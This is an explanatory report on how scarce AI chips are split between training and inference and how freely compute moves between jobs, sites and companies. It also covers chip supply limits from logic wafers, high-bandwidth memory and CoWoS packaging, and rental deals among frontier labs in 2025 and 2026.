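# How scarce AI chips are divided between training and inference, and how freely computing power can be moved

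## What the chips are used for, and what it means for compute to be interchangeable

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need computing power to train new models, to run the experiments that come before training, and to run finished models for customers. All three uses rely on the same few families of scarce, specialised chips, so an hour of chip time used to answer customers' questions cannot be used to develop the next model. People in the field call this computing power "compute", meaning the number and speed of the chips available and the time they run.

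*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent at the end of 2025, give or take half a million. The number it could put into its next model must be well below that, because around a billion people were using its products, and serving them also takes chips. How far below depends on whether chips can be switched between jobs, locations and companies. Compute is fungible, or interchangeable, to the extent that one unit can replace another without loss.

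### Counting chips

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic that AI models need. This arithmetic consists of enormous numbers of simple operations, most of which can happen at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known AI chips, but Google and Amazon also design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one operation on numbers with fractional parts, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it can do per second, written FLOP/s.

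The H100, the standard high-end chip of 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With more precise 16-bit numbers, its peak is half that, just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation chip, the TPUv7, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

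That is a measure of what chips can do on paper. Real jobs achieve only a share of the peak, known as utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The compute that goes into a job is therefore a product of four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that a four-month training run on 100,000 H100s would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula gives the same answer at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation.

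### Training, inference and rollouts

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets or adjusts the parameters, and inference is the computation that uses the trained parameters, without changing them, to produce output. Both process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training it takes 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies this rule to models that use all their parameters for every token. For such a model with 100 billion parameters, that means 200 billion FLOP for each token it generates and 600 billion for each token it learns from.

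Training and inference were easy to tell apart when training meant learning to predict a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers teach models to reason, mixes them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, such as a set of mathematics problems, and a checker scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and the changed model starts on a new batch. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is inference and uses the same software that runs models for customers, but its purpose is training.

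Inference can be a small part of reinforcement learning when measured in FLOP and most of it when measured in chip-hours. By the rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so rollouts make up a quarter of the total (a fifth if the method also runs a second, reference model over the same text). Gholipour and colleagues measured rollouts at 49% of the time in each training step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning, and they cite other measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. Rollouts take a larger share of time than of FLOP because chips tend to have lower utilisation when they generate text, and because in the simplest arrangement the whole system waits for the slowest rollouts to finish. The timings and the rule of thumb come from different systems, so the comparison is rough.

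### Research compute versus serving

Dividing compute into training and inference thus groups a rollout with a customer's request for a recipe, although the rollout helps build the next model and the request earns money from the current one. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who formerly led compute research at a RAND centre, proposed the division "R&D compute versus serving compute" instead. Heim's reason was that "people need to test ideas", which also takes chips.

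In this division, research compute is all the compute used to develop models, and serving is inference for customers. The common jobs are classified as follows.

| Job | What the chips do | Research or serving |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Mostly training | Research |
| Generating data to train on | Inference | Research |
| Rollouts | Inference | Research |
| Final training run | Training, with rollouts in its reinforcement learning stage | Research |
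| Staff use of the developer's own models | Inference | Research, if the staff are building models |
| Customer queries | Inference | Serving |

Staff use of models doesn't fit neatly into one category. Having a model write code for the next training run is research, but having it summarise a contract for the legal department is neither research nor customer use. Dean lists the automation of research by AI separately and estimates that it took only 1% of a leading company's compute in 2024, rising to 6% in 2027. The ambiguity therefore hardly matters for older data, but it will matter more as AI does more of the research.

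Heim's division is better because it reflects the choice managers face between improving the product and selling it. It also matches a difference in timing, since demand from users peaks when they are awake, as Heim pointed out, while training runs continuously.

Only part of research compute goes into the final training run, the one that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the work that comes before it as experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and models that the company trains but never releases. At the three companies they studied, final runs took less than a quarter of research spending, so treating research compute as the size of the next model would greatly overestimate that size.

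### Four ways in which compute can be interchangeable

In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Microsoft's chief executive told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company needs "fungibility of the fleet". Nadella was explaining why Microsoft had stopped work on some data centre sites, and he discussed chip generations, locations, workloads and customers together. An estimate of training compute needs to treat these separately, because compute can be interchangeable in one respect and not in another.

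Chips that one company uses can often go to a rival. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second site. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

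How many H100s another chip counts as depends on the job. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the two count the same in H100-equivalents. But the H200 has faster memory, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate text. Dean uses arithmetic speed to compare chips for training and memory speed to compare them for inference, where an H200 counts as 1.3 H100s.

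A chip's location can matter because of network links or because of law. Microsoft is connecting its sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with very fast links so that a single training job can use both, which would make a chip at one site nearly as good as a chip at the other. Customer data is harder to move. Nadella gave the example of a large site in Texas that may be excellent for training but unable to serve Europeans, because European rules on where data may go can forbid sending the request there, however fast the connection.

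The last kind, between uses, determines how much compute a developer could shift from serving customers to developing its next model. Nadella expected Microsoft's largest sites to do training, then data generation, then inference, "not like it's going to be used only for one workload forever". But a developer may not be able to move all of its compute this way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for those chips, but Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over such compute and so be unable to use it for research. Epoch AI estimates that this compute was roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025.

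Even a developer that fully controls its chips may not shift them much between research and serving users from day to day. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim wondered whether companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader replied that research teams get a compute budget in advance and queue enough experiments to keep it almost fully used, so compute does not shift that easily between research and serving. They could both be right if budgets are fixed within a day but can change over a quarter.

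A GPU in Texas can be interchangeable with other chips in some ways but not in others. Its owner could rent it to a different developer tomorrow, and that developer could use it for training this month and to serve American customers the next. But it could not process a query that has to stay in Europe.

### Why forecasters need the answer

Training compute has been one of the main drivers of AI progress, and some laws refer to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasters therefore want to know how large future training runs will be. Developers seldom publish this, so a common method is to start from the world's total compute and multiply it by successive fractions to estimate the size of a single run.

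Dean's forecast, written in April 2025 to support the scenario *AI 2027*, states the assumptions behind its estimate for a training run between July 2025 and February 2026. It starts from 18 million H100e worldwide, assigns 9% of them to the leading company, and assumes that 40% of the company's share goes to training runs, which makes about 650,000 H100e. Running these for eight months at 30% utilisation yields 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

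The first two factors have held up well. Nine percent of 18 million is 1.6 million, close to Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI. The 40% is much less certain. Dean calls that part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", and Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies that the final runs of released models took only about 7% of the total. Dean's category also covers attempts to scale up to the next generation. But if 7% were the right share for a released model, the run in the example would use 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP rather than 4 × 10²⁷.

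*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models will cross the legal thresholds, bases its split of compute on Dean's guess. It assigns 40% of compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. Its forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 depends partly on this training share, which now covers only released models.

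The share of compute that goes to final training runs also changes, and it can fall even as total compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the company's projected research spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

There is a deeper problem with any fixed share: it describes what developers have chosen to do, and says little about what they could do. If compute moves easily between uses, a developer that badly wanted a bigger model could ration its customers, postpone its experiments and have one, and a forecast from past shares would be too low. If it moves with difficulty, the share is closer to a real limit. To tell these cases apart, the estimate has to go through the supply of chips and each kind of interchangeability in turn:

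1. Estimate how many AI chips the world can make.
2. Work out who gets them, and whether a developer that wants more can take them from other buyers.
3. Check what each chip is good for, since a chip that suits serving may be a poor one for training.
4. Check whether chips in different places can train one model.
5. Check whose law and control the chips are under.
6. Work out how a developer should split its compute between research and serving, and how much of the research part should go to a final run.

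The result of the sixth step then needs to be compared with how real developers split their chips between training and inference, and with how quickly they can change that split. Until then, it isn't safe to multiply the numbers together to work out how large the next training run could be.

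## Step one: estimate how many AI chips can be made

An AI chip combines three scarce components: one or more processor dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins them. A shortage of any one limits how many chips manufacturers can finish. To estimate output, a forecaster works out how many chips the supply of each component would allow and takes the smallest number.

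### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia's B300, one of the main AI chips of 2026, is made from a 12-inch disc of silicon called a wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, prints circuits on the wafer in a factory (a "fab") and cuts it into rectangular dies. Its advanced processes have names such as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, and newer processes have smaller numbers. The B300 uses a version of 5 nm, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm.

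Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM by stacking memory dies. Each B300 needs eight of these stacks and two processor dies.

TSMC then joins the parts using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring with short, dense connections. Epoch AI explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. CoWoS capacity is also measured in wafers per month, but these wafers hold interposers, not processors.

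Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and add networking and cooling. A data centre operator must then install the servers and connect them to power before anyone can train a model on them.

In its chip components data, Epoch AI assumes that a processor wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before Nvidia or another designer sells the finished chip, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The chip must then be installed. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

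### The smallest of three limits

The calculation has four lines:

- Logic limit = processor wafers × usable dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip
- Memory limit = HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip
- Packaging limit = CoWoS wafers × working packages per wafer
- Output = the smallest of the three limits

Epoch AI has estimates of all three supplies for the last quarter of 2025, which can be used to calculate how many B300s the world could have made if every production line had been used for that chip alone. The calculation has to assume yields (the share of dies or packages that work), because TSMC and Nvidia do not publish them.

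The estimate starts with logic dies. The processor die in Nvidia's older H100 measures 814 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and each of the B300's two dies is about as large. About 63 such dies fit on a 12-inch wafer, which has the area of about 87, because the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular. We assume that 70% are usable, since Nvidia can switch off the faulty parts of a die and still sell it. That leaves 44 dies, enough for 22 chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers of the 5 nm family in the quarter, which would have been enough for 12.7 million B300s.

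Packaging allows far fewer chips. A B300 package is more than three times the size of one processor die, so only about 16 fit on a CoWoS wafer, and perhaps 15 of those work. Epoch AI's capacity estimates imply about 200,000 CoWoS wafers in the quarter, enough for about 3 million working chips.

Epoch AI measures the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in dollars, and estimates the world market at $11.2 billion for the quarter. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which would cost about $2,900 to $3,500 at an assumed price of $10 to $12 per gigabyte. The world's supply would therefore have been enough for 3.2 to 3.9 million B300s.

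| Component | World supply, last quarter of 2025 | Needed for B300s | B300s it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 576,000 wafers (TSMC, 5 nm) | 1 wafer per 22 chips | 12.7 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | $2,900–3,500 per chip | 3.2–3.9 million |
| CoWoS packaging | About 200,000 wafers | 1 wafer per 15 chips | 3.0 million |

Packaging limits production to about 3 million AI chips a quarter. The memory limit is only slightly higher, and different assumptions could make it the lower of the two. For instance, the two limits would be equal if memory cost $13 a gigabyte. Even at the lowest plausible yield, the supply of logic would allow far more chips than either limit.

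Three million B300s need about 136,000 processor wafers, or 13% of the world's output at 3 nm and 5 nm combined. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) actually used a similar share of advanced logic production in 2025, about 12%, but over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM.

Those shares also show which components AI companies could take from other industries. Most of the advanced processor wafers go into phones and ordinary computers, so AI chip designers can get more by outbidding the companies that make those devices. Almost nobody else uses CoWoS or HBM, so more of either has to come from new production.

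The estimate of 3 million B300s is a ceiling. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, they would provide 7.5 million H100e, but actual sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100e. Much of the packaging capacity went to older or smaller chips, which provide less computing power per wafer. Most chips sold in the quarter had also entered packaging in the previous one, when capacity was lower. Some chips also went into storage. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of the year, probably for Chinese customers. A forecast that multiplies packaging capacity by the specifications of the best chip will therefore be too high.

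### Supply in late 2026

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier. The 3 nm process brought in 33% of wafer revenue and the 5 nm process 28%, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the earnings call. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue as in late 2025, 3 nm sales were about $13 billion, up from $8 billion three quarters earlier. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 a wafer, that is an increase from 400,000 wafers to about 650,000, although price rises may account for part of it.

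TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the call that the company had nearly 20 fabs under construction. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm, with four new fabs:

| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
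| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Even this may not be enough to meet demand. Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

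Estimates of CoWoS capacity vary because TSMC does not publish it. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to estimate 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. Published numbers differ partly because they count different things. A year-end figure is higher than the year's average when capacity is growing. For example, if capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, the average is only about 86,000. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms are expanding too, so estimates that include their lines will be higher than those for TSMC alone.

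Wafers per month can also be misleading because packages are getting larger. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing packages nine and fourteen times the size of that die. Fewer large packages fit on a wafer, so the number of chips can grow more slowly than the number of wafers, although each chip does more.

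HBM is harder to track because its makers do not regularly report their HBM revenue separately. Micron put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. In June 2026 Nvidia approved all three makers as suppliers of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026). A memory stack that has not passed Nvidia's tests cannot replace one that has, even if both have the same capacity. Early estimates in the newsletter put SK Hynix's share of Rubin's supply at 60–70% and Samsung's at 20–30%.

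### Why supply responds slowly

The supply of AI chips responds to higher prices more slowly than supply in most markets. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, but no price could have produced many more chips that year. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a developer needs about six months to buy tens of thousands of GPUs and one to two years to build a data centre for them. A major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, partly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits.

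Some companies build faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and another TSMC fab in Tainan is due to start production less than two years after the company announced it. TSMC may have begun preparing before the announcement, and it already has fabs on the site. Epoch AI's figure of four to five years is probably too long for such a project, but even a fab built this quickly would open too late to make chips that a developer wants in 2027.

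Until then, TSMC has to increase production in its existing buildings. Chipmaking tools need a clean room, where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits, and building one is a large part of the work of building a fab. TSMC is therefore converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to 3 nm production, which uses existing clean rooms. But this reduces capacity for 5 nm, the process used to make the B300, so the gain in AI chips is smaller than the gain in 3 nm wafers.

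TSMC also has good reason not to build as much capacity as its customers ask for. A fab costs almost as much to own when idle as when busy, so TSMC would bear much of the loss if demand for AI fell before the new fabs opened. Customers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need. On the October call, an analyst asked how TSMC would avoid overbuilding if electricity, funding or another component held AI back. TSMC had already started sending staff to check the progress and power supply of data centres in the United States, and Wei said the results were good.

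Those checks matter because power is the last requirement for putting a chip to use. Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build. A power shortage does not reduce the number of chips TSMC can make, but it can leave them unused in a warehouse. Buyers who cannot switch on their chips will eventually order fewer.

### Which limit binds now, and which is next

Bottlenecks in AI chip production have shifted, though forecasters sometimes assume they will last. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by roughly doubling its CoWoS capacity during 2025. The B300 calculation shows that memory was about as scarce as packaging by the end of that year.

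The evidence for 2026 conflicts. TechSoda argued in July that packaging was catching up and that HBM had become the real limit. That same month, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when asked about competition from Intel's packaging technology. Wei knows TSMC's order book directly, while TechSoda relies partly on early supply-chain estimates. But Wei was speaking about TSMC's own product and had no reason to compare it with memory.

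Spending data gives some support to TechSoda's account. Epoch AI found that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. But this is weak evidence of scarcity, because newer chips also contain more memory. Most likely, HBM and packaging were both close to limiting chip production in 2026, with HBM supply slightly tighter for Rubin. If so, adding only one of them would raise output a little before the other became the limit.

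Processor wafers are the most likely next bottleneck. They looked plentiful in the B300 calculation because the chips could draw on all of TSMC's 5 nm production, but AI chips are moving to 3 nm, where there is less spare capacity. If the same 3 million chips had used 3 nm dies of the same size, they would have taken about a third of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in late 2025, in competition with phones and other processors. AI chip designers can probably outbid phone makers, but only for some of the wafers, and none of the new 3 nm fabs opens before 2027. Earlier in 2026, TSMC expected shortages to last through 2027, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* (2026).

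A forecast for 2028 should therefore re-estimate all three limits for that year's chips. A forecast that extrapolates only CoWoS capacity could be far too low if designers find other ways to package their chips, or far too high if memory or 3 nm wafers run out first.

### How fast the world's stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI publishes two growth rates that measure different quantities over different periods. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

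Much of the difference between the 3.3 and 2.5 figures comes from the periods they cover. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 3.3 figure includes that surge, while the 2.5 figure covers only the period after it.

The two rates also measure different things. One is the growth of the total stock of chips, and the other is the growth of the amount buyers add to it each quarter. When additions slow down after a surge, the stock keeps growing at a faster rate than additions for a while, because it was small when the surge began. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, that the stock tripled during the year, and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The first two rows of the following table follow from these figures.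 The other two assume that additions grow 2.5-fold each year.

| Year | Added (million H100e) | Total at year-end (million H100e) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5× | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027, if additions grow 2.5× | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |

The annual growth factor of the total falls towards 2.5 even though the growth of additions doesn't slow any further. Extending the 3.3 rate from the end of 2025 gives 218 million H100e for the end of 2027 instead of 137 million. The recent growth of additions is a better starting point for forecasts. It is also closer to the 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

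Additions may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of its July quarter. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026.

Packaging figures show how much of this growth depends on better chips. If CoWoS capacity rises steadily through the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, TSMC can process about 1.6 times as many CoWoS wafers in 2026 as in 2025. For additions of computing power to grow 2.5-fold, each wafer must also provide about 1.6 times as much computing power. A delay to Rubin would therefore slow the growth of compute even if every fab and packaging line opened on time.

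### Orders, sales and running chips

Adding up news reports of large compute deals gives the wrong answer, because some deals move chips that already exist and others cover many years. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from xAI, for instance, added nothing to the world's supply, although it would appear in a list of deals as a large new order. Anthropic also signed multi-year contracts for several gigawatts with Amazon and Google in April 2026, but Amazon's target for that year was one gigawatt of its Trainium chips.

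Announced ambitions are even less reliable. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Orders are useful evidence of demand, but when demand exceeds supply, as it did throughout 2026, output depends on the three component limits.

Sales figures are much better, but they include chips that haven't been installed yet. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Dean's forecast assumed 18 million for a training run around that time, which is between the number sold and the number running.

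The gap between chips sold and chips running widens as sales grow. If additions grow by 2.5 times in 2026, buyers will have about 53 million H100e by the end of the year, but only about 42 million will be running if installation lags by one quarter, and 33 million if it lags by two. In May, Epoch AI forecast growth of two to three times for the year, which would put the total sold between 40 million and 60 million. A reasonable estimate of the world's usable compute for a training run that starts in January 2027 is therefore 33 to 42 million H100e, and the uncertainty about installation matters nearly as much as the uncertainty about production.

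## Step two: work out who gets the chips

Any one developer will have only a fraction of the chips running at the start of 2027. The size of that fraction depends on the chain of contracts from TSMC to the company that uses the chips, and on how easily companies can rent out or give up the chips they hold.

### From TSMC to the lab

Nvidia designs chips but owns no fabs, so it orders wafers and packaging from TSMC and memory from the HBM makers. It sells the finished chips to server makers and cloud companies. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, which places its own orders with TSMC. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave install the chips and rent them out, often to frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get a share of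 their parent companies' chips, and xAI mostly uses its own data centres.

Reserving capacity early gives a chip company a large advantage, because TSMC can't add much within a year. Nvidia says in its annual reports that it places orders it cannot cancel, well ahead of need, and pays premiums and deposits to secure supply. These commitments would be costly if demand fell, but in a shortage they leave less capacity for rivals. For example, if TSMC could process 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month and Nvidia had reserved 60,000 of them, Google, Amazon and AMD would have at most 40,000 to share, however many customers wanted their chips.

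Reservations slow Nvidia's rivals but don't shut them out, as the rapid growth of Broadcom's TPU shipments shows. A lab that can't get enough Nvidia chips can use other designs, as Anthropic does with TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. But all these chips need advanced packaging and HBM, so switching designers affects how soon a lab gets chips more than it affects the total supply.

When orders exceed supply, a designer must also choose between customers. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it allots to each one, but several deals show that suppliers give some customers financial backing. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which will buy up to 2 gigawatts (GW) of AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. (Companies often measure large orders by the electric power the chips draw.) Broadcom has guaranteed debt that pays for Anthropic's TPUs. Smaller buyers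 seldom have such backing. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that rent compute from clouds and resell it. Some had so much trouble finding enough compute that they began to buy chips themselves.

### What five frontier labs had at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five labs could use in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last column below shows each median divided by 16 million H100e, the number running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install.

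| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips running. In May, Epoch AI had concluded from earlier estimates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. But if chips take two quarters to install, only 12 million H100e were running and the five labs had 51% of them.

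OpenAI's number is the best supported of the large ones, because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity to computing power using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had, which gives about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt.

Anthropic's number is less certain. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, which would be about 1.3 million H100e at the same conversion rate. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's, which alone would suggest closer to 0.7 million. The two estimates are compatible if much of the capacity arrived late in the year.

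For Google and Meta, the difficulty is working out how each company divides its chips internally. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other firm, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of the rest ranks search results, videos and advertisements. A forecaster who assumed DeepMind had all of Google's chips would overestimate DeepMind's compute about threefold. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook.

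Epoch AI doesn't try to fully break down the compute outside the five labs. It suggests that this compute likely goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Much of this compute is on chips that a frontier lab could use if it outbid the current user.

### How compute changed hands in 2026

Anthropic began 2026 with too few chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a developer conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that this caused "difficulties with compute", which had led the company to limit how much customers could use.

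OpenAI had already tried to use the shortage to its advantage. In April it sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). The memo described Anthropic as short of compute and compared Anthropic's 1.4 GW with OpenAI's 1.9 GW, Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI said it planned to have 30 GW by 2030. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had an obvious motive for the comparison, but Amodei's account a month later supports the claim that Anthropic was short of compute.

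A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so Anthropic could not have built one in time. Instead, it rented Colossus 1 from xAI, which had become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal gave Anthropic over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts within a month. The day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding product for most paying subscribers.

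SpaceX could spare the site because it was moving its own training to the newer Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Under the terms in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June 2026, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

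The figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total over the deal's full term. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Because SpaceX could take the chips back, a forecast of Anthropic's compute in 2028 should not count on them.

That flexibility was expensive. If the monthly payment covered only the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, the price would be about $7.80 per GPU-hour. The true price is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. It also cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

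Anthropic's longer contracts are much larger but deliver later:

| Partner | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | Starts in 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity | Not stated |
| Fluidstack, a cloud company | $50 billion | Not stated |

Adding these together could count some chips twice. For instance, some of the TPUs in the Fluidstack data centres may also count towards the agreement with Google and Broadcom.

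By late November, some AI developers were giving up rented compute. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 (Parekh 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen AI startups quietly looking for others to take over their excess capacity. One broker described a well-known startup that was reselling compute even though its main business earned tens of millions of dollars a month (McKay 2026, *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*).

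The brokers' stories are anecdotes with at least two explanations. Some startups probably rented too much compute. Others may only be between training runs, when one broker expected companies to rent out their chips. Either way, a developer who needs compute temporarily can now get some that another developer has already paid for.

### Rental prices

Rents rose for most of 2026 and then began to fall in the autumn. The available figures cover different chips and kinds of contract:

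| Period | Chip or measure | Price or change |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | GPU-hours in general | Up about 30% |
| Mid-October | H100, completed deals | $2.74 an hour |
| Mid-October | H100, advertised | $3.53 an hour |
| Late August to late November | B200 | Up 48% |
| Early to late November | B200 | Down about 9% |
| Early to late November | H200 | Down 16% |
| Mid-October to late November | B300 | Down 24% |

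The two H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices were 29% higher than those in completed deals, so a forecaster who used price lists to convert a lab's spending into chips would underestimate the number of chips. The autumn price changes come from Parekh, whose figures for the falls draw on an index of actual rental deals.

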